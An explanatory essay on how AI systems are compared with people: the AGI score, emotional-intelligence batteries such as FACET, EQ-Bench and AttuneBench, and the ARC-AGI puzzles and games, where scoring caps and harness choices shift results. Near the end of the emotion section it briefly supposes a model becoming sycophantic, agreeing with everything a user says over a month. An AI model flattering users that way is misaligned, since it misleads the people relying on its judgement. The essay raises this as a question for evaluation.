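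Rating a system by its lowest score makes sense for a job that needs every ability, but it is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie at zero because neither could store new memories, even though GPT-5 scored 6 points higher in mathematics and 7 higher in reasoning. Adding test batteries can also lower a system's lowest score but never raise it, and when scores are noisy, some of that drop is due to chance.

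Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and say that the total "could be misleading", as with a system that scores 90% but has amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile. They defend equal weights on the grounds that nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI system, so favouring reasoning, for example, would carry over an assumption from people.

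The underlying disagreement is over how well one ability can replace another. A model with no long-term memory can reread its notes or a whole codebase at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. If they're right, the average score is too high. If the workarounds are good enough for most jobs, a zero for storage overstates the weakness, and the coherence-based score overstates it further.

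A system that keeps its own notes between sessions might score anywhere from zero to nearly full marks on the storage tests, depending on whether the grader counts the notes as memory or as a tool. The testing rules partly settle this, since the tests take place in a new session with external tools switched off. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the conditions for memory tests are among the designers' discretionary choices and need to be disclosed.

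### Contamination

Many of the AGI score's thresholds refer to public benchmarks, which may be in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies sometimes train on material similar or identical to the tests. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, and they keep their two sets of Raven's matrices private. For many sub-tests, a passing score counts only if the system also passes checks for memorisation and robustness.

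They also reply that their definition specifies tasks, not datasets. A system usually has to pass a benchmark to earn the points, but passing is not enough, and graders can substitute better tests as they appear. This makes the AGI score harder to game but harder to reproduce. Graders use their own judgement for abilities that have examples but no fixed test, and the designers accept that different people may arrive at different totals.

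Contamination matters less for general knowledge sub-tests than for matrix puzzles. General knowledge sub-tests are meant to measure learned facts, and a model that learned the name of the first US president from its training data knows it in much the same sense as a person who learned it at school. Matrix puzzles are meant to test reasoning, which a model can skip if it has already seen the answer. The new items in the AIQ Benchmark avoid this problem at first, but they can enter later training data once they are published.

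### Sub-tests that machines pass by a different route

Test scores can be hard to interpret even when the items are new. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, note that a model can reach a correct answer by sound reasoning, by completing a memorised pattern, by using a search tool or by a lucky association, and that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these. They recommend varying the test conditions to see which answers remain correct.

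Digit Span is the clearest example in the Wechsler study of how converting a test to text can change it. People hear the digits and have to remember them, so they start making errors as the string gets longer. The models had the digits in the prompt while they wrote their answers, which is closer to copying from a page. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that converting the tests to text gave models an advantage on some of them, and list the difference from normal testing conditions as a limitation. A working-memory score of 150 is still evidence that a model can handle short strings, but it doesn't show that the model will keep track of a complicated conversation.

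The AGI score has a similar difficulty with the Stroop task, one of its tests for naming things quickly. People name the colour of a printed word and slow down when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The test works for people because they read automatically, which interferes with naming the colour. To pass, a system must slow down by less than 90 milliseconds. A program that took exactly ten seconds over every word would have a slowdown of zero, so the measure needs the separate requirement that the system perform at least as well as a typical adult.

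Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit such problems by testing many narrow abilities, since broad tasks leave more room for workarounds. They also admit that some sub-tests aren't directly equivalent for people and AI systems. For example, people picture things in their heads or draw them with a pencil, while an AI system generates a picture through ordinary computation, so the researchers treat the picture only as a proxy for imagination.

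### Norms that run out at the top

All ten models repeated nine digits in order, the longest string in the Wechsler test, as did 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29. This part of the test therefore cannot distinguish those people from a model that could repeat a thousand digits.

Combining several sub-tests raises the limit only a little. The highest working-memory score in the study was 150. Under a normal curve, about one person in 2,300 scores that high, so any norm group would include few such people.

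The ceiling also distorts comparisons between abilities. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that the models were consistently weaker at arithmetic than at repeating and rearranging digits, but four of the ten got the maximum score on both, so the test can't show which they were better at.

The AGI score reaches its maximum sooner. A system at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices gets the same points as one that outscores every person, and a system that writes a thousand times faster than a person gets the same single point as one that barely matches human speed. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they set out to define human-level AI, not to grade anything above it. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so later improvements can't raise its score in that domain.

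## Tests of emotional ability

Questions about emotions are more open to dispute than algebra problems, because two sensible people can disagree about what a crying colleague feels or needs. Psychologists have been writing tests of *emotional intelligence* (the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions) since the 1990s. They still don't agree on who should decide which answers are right, and this is also a problem for AI researchers who use the tests.

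The tests cover four rather different abilities:

| Ability | Example of an item | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emotion | Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He plays it down, and she asks if he'd like her to get out of the way. What emotion is she hiding? | Dissatisfaction or anger |
| Understanding its causes | Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves. What is Alfonso most likely to feel? | Relief |
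| Choosing a good response | A colleague who is losing his job starts crying, ten minutes before your meeting. Which of five things do you do? | The action that a theory of conflict management favours |
| Handling a conversation | A woman writes that her husband came home late for their anniversary dinner with no gift, though he had reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Write a reply | A judge prefers replies that notice why this hurt so much |

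The items about Alfonso and the colleague come from human tests that Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave to language models in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. The other two items come from FACET, a battery of 480 items in English and Chinese that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Even the anniversary item requires only one reply, so it tests only a small part of a conversation. Many batteries don't require a reply. *EmoBench*, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024), has 400 questions on understanding emotions and applying that understanding, and the application questions only require picking the best solution from a list.

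### Who decides which answer is right

The answer key for Alfonso's test comes from appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a particular way of judging a situation, so the key is only as accurate as the theory. When something unpleasant goes away, for example, the correct answer is "relief", even if most test takers choose "joy".

Other designers ask experts for the correct answers. In one FACET item, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom behaving promiscuously at his bachelor party. The bride, who is also a friend, asks if you noticed anything. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Another option, telling her to talk to the groom, earns no marks, though many sensible people would choose it. Nine leading models of 2025 scored between 57% and 70% on items like this, and some of the lost marks may reflect disagreement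 with the experts.

The remaining common scoring method is to give credit for the answer most people choose. Users of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, the best-known test of emotional intelligence, can score responses against the answers of either experts or a large general sample.

If a test counts the majority's answer as correct, a rating of "far beyond human" means that a system's answers are extremely close to what people usually say. Suppose a test has 20 items, and on each of them 60% of people give the majority's answer. If the items are independent, the average person scores 12, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A system that always gives the majority's answer scores 20, for a z-score of about 3.7 and a standard score of about 155. Wechsler's scale labels that "very superior", although a poll would provide all the same answers. A system with better insight, which noticed a resentment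 that most people miss, would score lower.

Treating the majority's answer as correct works for some questions, such as which emotion a photograph evokes in most viewers, where the majority is right by definition. It is a problem for questions about what one particular person feels, because most people could get the answer wrong.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) bases its answer key on participants' own reports. Participants held real conversations with AI models and then recorded, turn by turn, what they had felt and how they would have liked the model to respond. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the participants know this. That seems mostly right about feelings, though people can misread their own. Participants' preferences are a less convincing standard for good replies, because someone who wants flattery will mark flattery as correct.

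### Six models on five human tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1), along with DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot 365. The five tests were:

- the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), with 44 short situations and an expert key
- the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), which includes Alfonso
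- GEMOK-Blends, where a longer story describes someone's thoughts, expression and heartbeat, and the test taker names the two emotions involved
- two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), one on regulating your own emotions at work and one on managing other people's

Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. Every model scored above the human average on every test.

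Those people were mostly university students. The second half of the study happens to provide another human baseline, because it had adults in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, take the original tests (in short versions for STEM and STEU). Under a normal curve, the models' average scores fall at these percentiles of the two groups:

| Test | Models' average | Validation sample, mean (SD) | Models' percentile | Prolific sample, mean (SD) | Models' percentile |
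|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78% | 52% (7) | 99.99th | 69% (14) | 74th |
| STEU | 78% | 60% (13) | 92nd | 63% (13) | 88th |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% | 67% (18) | 84th | 68% (14) | 89th |
| GECo Regulation | 86% | 56% (11) | 99.7th | 54% (12) | 99.6th |
| GECo Management | 75% | 45% (18) | 95th | 54% (15) | 92nd |

The models score above the human average on all five tests. About one in 10,000 Australian undergraduates would match their STEM score, compared with about one in four adults on Prolific. Some of that difference may come from the short version of STEM, which has 18 items and could be easier. On the other four tests, the models rank about the same against either group.

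The two GECo tests have the largest gaps between models and people in the original comparison, at 30 points each, and their wording may explain part of this. Test takers say what they *would* think or do. In one Regulation item, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. An honest person may admit to thinking that the boss is always unfair, and lose marks for it. People scored 56%, when picking two of the four options at random would score 50% on average, yet most adults probably know that brooding is unhelpful. A language model has no boss and no such habits to report, so it presumably picks what a sensible person ought to think. If so, the test compares people's habits with a model's knowledge. Schlegel and colleagues make a related point in the models' favour, that people often know how to handle an emotional situation but are too tired or upset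 to do it, while a model can apply what it knows every time.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. The models did best on the Regulation test, whose items are under copyright, while the items of STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online. This is some evidence against memorisation, though copyright doesn't reliably keep a text out of training data.

The paper's significance tests look more certain than they should because they count 60 runs by six models as 60 separate test takers, but this probably doesn't matter with gaps this large. Items that people found easier also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 105 items compared.

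Other researchers had already obtained high scores with different tests. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reported the result stated in the title. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 scored 97 on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, where French men average 56 and French women 59, a z-score of about 4.2 against either average. Test takers describe in their own words how the characters in a story would feel, and raters give more credit for specific and varied emotion words. This gives an advantage to fluent writers, including language models.

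### When a model writes the test

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, including the answer key. To check that it hadn't just reworded the old items, they asked 434 people to rate how similar the new scenarios were to the originals. About 12% of the 105 new scenarios closely resembled an original, mostly in their setting. Another 467 people, in five groups of 90 to 97, took both versions of one test without knowing that a model had written one of them.

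| Test | People's score, original | People's score, model-written | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short version | 69% | 93% | 0.35 |
| STEU, short version | 63% | 62% | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.27 |
| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | 0.42 |
| All five together | 62% | 63% | 0.46 |

The main result, that the two sets of tests were equally difficult, holds for the average in the last row and for STEU, but not for the other four tests. The model made STEM so easy that most people got nearly everything right, and it made GEMOK-Blends much harder. These two errors roughly cancelled out, so a designer who needs to replace one sub-test can't rely on the average.

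The low score on the new GEMOK-Blends is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT-4 set the key, so when few people chose the "correct" answer, either the item was difficult or the key was wrong. For STEU, internal consistency (how well a test's items agree with one another, where 1 is perfect) fell from an already low 0.41 to 0.11. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can produce a useful first draft of a test, but that designers still need to try the items on people and discard the bad ones. The results support that, and they are still fairly impressive for a 2023 model that wrote most of each test from a single prompt.

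### EQ-Bench and its change of method

Samuel Paech released the first version of EQ-Bench in 2023. A model read a short, usually tense dialogue and predicted how intensely a character would feel several emotions. For example, it might rate from 0 to 10 the surprise, anger, relief and guilt of a man whose sister has just announced that she is selling the family house. The closer its ratings were to the reference answers, the higher it scored. According to *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the dialogues.

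The test was cheap and easy to score, and it separated strong models from weak ones. But as Lubrano and colleagues point out, its scores correlated strongly with those on general reasoning benchmarks, so it wasn't clear that the test measured anything specifically emotional. It also didn't require models to reply to anyone, so a model that correctly rated the man's anger at 8 could still have written him a bad reply.

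The current version, EQ-Bench 3, tests what its documentation calls "active" skills instead of asking for short answers. In some tasks, the model role-plays a situation such as a parenting problem or a conflict at work, and writes down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before replying. In others, it analyses a transcript. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default, can mark each performance against a rubric or compare two models' performances on eight criteria, which include empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity, and whether the reply validates or challenges the person as the scene requires.

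According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, most of the 45 role-play scenarios consist of prompts written in advance for three turns. The next message is therefore usually the same whatever the model replies, even if the reply would have made a real person cry or leave.

The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system that chess players use. In its usual form, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

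P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero or human average. LLM Stats lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at 1,586, but this rating doesn't show how well it handles a quarrel compared with a family therapist or a teenager, because neither has been rated.

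Researchers could fix this by entering people's replies in the tournament. If a few hundred adults each answered some of the scenarios, a model's rating would imply how often it beats a typical adult. The result would still depend on the judge's taste, and the evidence on whether model judges agree with people is mixed. Lv and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. On RP-Bench, a community benchmark for role-play, model judges' rankings had correlations of −0.31 to −0.07 with a ranking from 2,013 human votes, so the judges tended slightly to favour what people liked less. But those voters were judging role-play in general, and a judge that is bad at predicting which story people enjoy could still recognise a kind reply. I would trust the EQ-Bench ranking much more if people had checked a decent sample of the verdicts.

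### Tone of voice

"I'm fine" can be sincere or furious, depending on how someone says it. Text-only tests have to replace tone of voice with context, as in Mary's case. Tests for people often include tone. For example, the Geneva test has a part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues left that part out.

*SpeechEQ* (2026) tests voice systems on multi-turn spoken dialogues in which they must use cues from the speech as well as the words. Its designers object that earlier tests used either isolated text or passive listening. Speech is harder to score than text. In Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, the benchmark's developers say that automated evaluators can't yet replace human listeners when a judgement depends on perception and social interpretation. Tests of emotion in speech will therefore probably remain slower and more expensive than EQ-Bench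 for a while.

Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 review for the claim that software already recognised emotions from video, audio and text about as accurately as people. That claim is about labelling recordings, which is a different task from noticing on a video call that someone has gone quiet and deciding whether to mention it.

### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In the classic test, a false-belief task, a child hears that Nadia put a cake in the cupboard and went out, and that her brother then moved it to the fridge. The child has to say where Nadia will look for it. A child who answers "the fridge" hasn't separated what Nadia believes from what is true.

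Newer language models do better on such tasks than older ones, but Schlegel and colleagues note evidence that small changes to a prompt can disrupt their performance. For instance, the cupboard could have a glass door, so that Nadia would see that the cake was gone. Lv and colleagues summarise the research as showing that models handle nested beliefs ("she thinks that he thinks...") well but are less reliable with hints and social blunders.

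Every model scored lower on FACET's items about hidden emotions than on its items about openly expressed ones. The best score on hidden emotions was 58% in Chinese and 38% in English. In one item, a junior employee whose senior has dismissed his proposal asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled his emotion as grievance, while the experts labelled it as aversion or dissatisfaction. This distinction is fairly fine, and the scoring is demanding because a test taker has to choose from 62 emotions and match the key exactly. The main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether 38% is below the human average.

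AttuneBench tests theory of mind in real conversations. Eleven US adults held 200 conversations on topics such as money, friends and hobbies, each with at least five exchanges. At each turn, the participant compared three replies: the model's original, a second attempt based on the participant's preferences, and one the participant wrote. Each of the eleven models under test then read the conversations and predicted the participants' feelings and choices.

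Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies the participant preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For five of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking of the three replies was on average slightly negatively correlated with the participant's. One possible reason is that participants preferred the replies they had written themselves, while the models ranked polished ones higher. The models were better at judging what a reply had done (at least 83% correct) than what the participant would have wanted it to do (77% to 83%).

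Eleven participants is a small sample, no matter how many conversations they have. Turning the scores into a rating also requires a human comparison. A stranger reading the same transcripts might score no higher than 65%, while the participant's best friend might score much higher.

### Do written tests predict good conversation?

Schlegel and colleagues argue that accurate reasoning about emotions is a prerequisite for emotionally intelligent behaviour. This is plausible, since it's hard to comfort someone if you misread how they feel. But a prerequisite for a skill may not be a good predictor of it. For example, every concert pianist can read music, so a sight-reading test wouldn't show which of them plays best.

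FACET provides the most direct evidence, because the same nine models took both kinds of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversational replies in pairs, and Lv and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. Four of the nine show the range:

| Model | Written items, English | Conversation rating, English | Written items, Chinese | Conversation rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 | 63% | 825 |
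| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1,041 | 64% | 1,088 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1,263 | 52% | 1,214 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 891 | 47% | 996 |

GPT-5 ranked near the top on the written items, but eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese conversation. Kimi K2's results were roughly the reverse. Across all nine models, the published written and conversational scores correlate at about −0.1 in English and −0.2 in Chinese. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

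On the anniversary item, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the woman's feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out that the husband had remembered a colleague's occasion but forgotten hers. A judge would understandably prefer the second reply, but the judging rules also put GPT-5's style at a disadvantage. Replies of more than about 300 English words had to be clearly better to win, and Lv and colleagues chose Gemini as judge partly because it penalised replies that were correct but formulaic. A user who wanted a plan might have ranked the two models differently.

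The separate conversation scores are kinder to the written tests. In English, GPT-5 was last for matching the user's mood and for sounding natural, but second for helping the user to cope. So its knowledge about emotions may well have reached its replies, in a form that the judge found cold. (In Chinese it was second from last even at helping the user to cope.)

AttuneBench gives mixed evidence on whether models that understand emotions better also respond better. Of the eleven models tested, Qwen 2.5 72B was the best at estimating how participants would rate a conversation's emotional quality, but a model judge ranked its own replies last. Qwen was also last at predicting participants' preferences, while Claude Opus 4.6 was second at this and ranked first for its replies. Predicting what someone wants to hear may therefore be a better guide to a model's conversational ability than naming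 what they feel. This comparison rests on only two models, though, and Lubrano and colleagues found that the rankings on their different measures were largely independent. They treat the scores for written replies as supplementary because they come from a single judge.

Comparisons with people are more encouraging for AI. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which raters scored ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum higher than doctors' answers for both quality and empathy. The model was GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards. But a doctor answering strangers on a forum probably writes quickly, and may care more about getting the diagnosis right than about sounding warm. The study shows that a model can give more empathetic answers than people receive in that setting, which matters to patients, but it doesn't show that a model can do better than a doctor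 who has time and the patient in the room.

All of these tests are also short. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin ask whether a system becomes more sycophantic as a user becomes more emotionally invested, which a single reply cannot show. A model could write a good answer about the anniversary dinner and then, over the following month, agree with everything the woman said about her husband.

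## Reasoning tests built for machines and checked on people

Most reasoning puzzles have one right answer, so scoring them causes fewer disputes than scoring tests of emotion. But AI systems improve at the puzzles sometimes because they reason better and sometimes because they have practised on thousands of similar ones, and both have happened with the ARC-AGI series. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, released harder puzzles in March 2025 and, a year later, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves.

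Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that plays superhuman chess after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who learns a card game in five minutes.

### Static puzzles (2019)

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. One hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains several blue shapes, only one of which has a hole, and each second grid contains just that shape, coloured red.

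The rules draw only on "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle is unique, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. It describes panels of human testers for the second and third versions, but none for the first.

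AI systems did badly for years. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers.

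In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 *semi-private* puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests, so they could leak.

After o3, ARC-AGI-1 had little room left for higher scores. Blind search through ready-made operations could also solve tasks with short rules, and that isn't the efficient learning Chollet wanted to measure. With 100 operations, a one-step rule has 100 candidates, while a four-step rule has 100 million.

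### Harder puzzles (2025)

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format, but its puzzles may require several rules applied in sequence or contain symbols that the test taker has to interpret. To extend the invented example, a shape's new colour could depend on how many holes it has, with a small key in the corner of the grid showing which colour goes with each number.

The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who between them solved every one. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on the first version.

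*ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winner of the 2025 competition, a small model that a team at NVIDIA had trained on synthetic puzzles, scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher. By December 2025, the best model scored 37.6% by itself, and the best system with added "refinement" software scored 54% (ARC Prize, 2025). The company Poetiq soon reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that Poetiq's software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects any errors, and combines several independent attempts. By the time the third version appeared, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier versions as effectively saturated.

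The Foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data may cover so many of the possible puzzles that any private test puzzle closely resembles one already in the data. This gets around the protection against memorised answers, because the model never needs to see the actual test.

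The Foundation's evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, in which 3 conventionally stands for green. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)". This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC data. It's weaker evidence of training on millions of similar puzzles, because a model could learn the colours from public puzzles and the programs people have written to solve them.

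### Games without instructions (2026)

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo key and the option to click a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

In an invented game, the screen shows an orange square, grey walls and three striped blocks. The player presses a key and the orange square moves left. A few moves later it bumps into a block, which turns 90 degrees. After some experimenting, the player guesses that all three blocks have to point the same way, and when they do, the next level begins. It has the same blocks, plus a wall that appears whenever the square stands still.

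In these games, the player has to find the evidence rather than getting it all at once, as in a static puzzle. The player also has to work out what counts as winning and recover when a plan fails. The first level is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers wanted levels that couldn't be solved by guessing, so they aimed for random play to solve each level, apart from the tutorials, no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

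The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. This is meant to make it less useful to practise on similar tasks, which was too easy with the earlier versions.

The human testing was much more thorough than for most AI benchmarks. In a San Francisco test centre, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and were asked to stop after about 20 minutes on any one game. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. For many games, six or more did.

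The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true in the sense that at least one person solved each game. A single tester might have failed many of them.

### From actions to a score

ARC-AGI-3 grades *action efficiency*, the number of moves a system needs to finish a level compared with the number people needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human figure and a is the number of actions the AI system took. If people need 10 actions, the scores are:

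| Actions taken by the AI system | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

Squaring the ratio sharply lowers the score for wasted moves. Without it, a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still get 50%. The first row is mostly hypothetical, because the Foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions to save money. A model that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and get nothing for the level.

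To set h, the Foundation ranks only the people who completed the level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. Suppose ten people try a one-level game. Four give up, and the other six need 10, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 actions, so h is 20. The four who needed 20 actions or fewer get full marks, the other two finishers get 64% and 44%, and the four who gave up get zero. The ten people average 51%, even though 100% is meant to represent human level.

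The real figure seems close to that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the Foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. So a model that scores 60% may be well short of the Foundation's human standard and still do better than most of the testers.

### Where the score stops

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the system completed, so a system that finishes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played. The final score is the average over all games.

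The Foundation also caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 for each level, because otherwise a system that found a two-move trick for a 20-move level would get a ratio of 10 and a score of 10,000% after squaring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's formula squares the capped ratio, so a level can be worth up to 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. A system that beats people by 15% on each of the first four levels of a five-level game and is half as efficient as they are on the last would score 96.5% under the formula and 85% with the 115% maximum.

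Whichever cap applies, no game can score above 100%. If one system matches the human figure on every level and another needs only a third as many moves, both get 100%. Credit for beating people on one level can only make up for a slow performance on another. The test can therefore show that a system has reached the standard of a typical successful tester, but not how far it exceeds that standard.

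Removing the caps would help only a little, because every level has a minimum number of moves that nobody can beat, even with full knowledge of the rules. If people need 30 moves and the minimum is 20, the best possible ratio is 1.5. A perfect player would then score 225%, and no player could score higher.

The score also doesn't measure anything that happens between moves. A model can reason at length or simulate hundreds of moves internally without using an action. The Foundation partly makes up for this by reporting the cost of each run next to the score.

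### One model, two ratings

At launch, the best models scored next to nothing on the semi-private games. Six months later, one of them had nearly full marks:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and actions during a test. The Foundation's original harness was deliberately plain. It gave every model the same short prompt, which said that the model was playing a game and should try to win, and it provided no tools.

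OpenAI objected in July that this harness limited its model's memory. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames at most. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, and on a level that long, the harness could drop the earliest moves before the model finished.

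OpenAI reran the public games with two of its usual settings. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the history when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the interface that provides these settings, but the explanation that the model had played badly because it lost its reasoning after every move is convincing.

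The Foundation had already argued against special harnesses. In one of its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of a game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. These results are a good reason to distrust software designed for particular games, but a weak argument against letting a model keep its earlier reasoning, which helps with almost any long task and which ChatGPT does anyway.

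By September, the Foundation was publishing scores under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the two settings OpenAI had wanted. It preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $1,000 | Provider Adapter cost, to the nearest $1,000 |
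|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

GPT-6 Astra's runs cost less when it reasoned more per move, because it needed fewer moves. The extra reasoning also raised its score a lot with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference to the score with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter scores are near the ceiling and their order looks like noise, so the much-quoted 99.9% is best read as "about 99%".

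The Standard score is meant for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. It measures how well a model plays when it can remember only what it writes down. These terms aren't quite neutral, because a model whose training relied on retained reasoning will lose more performance when the harness removes it. The Provider Adapter score measures the model with the memory its developer supplies, which is closer to what a customer gets. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves.

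The choice still mattered in December, when Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported these scores for the latest models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the Standard harness, but by 2.5 points with each company's own adapter. From the Standard results alone, Gemini would seem far behind people at learning new games, while from the adapter results it would seem to have more or less caught up with them.

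A purpose-built harness can raise scores even further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 95.35% on the public games without changing the model. Their software, Schema, has the model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against all events so far, and use it to plan moves. The comparison slightly favors Schema, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher setting and kept the better result. Even so, the gain is more than 80 points, on a scale where the average tester gets about 48.

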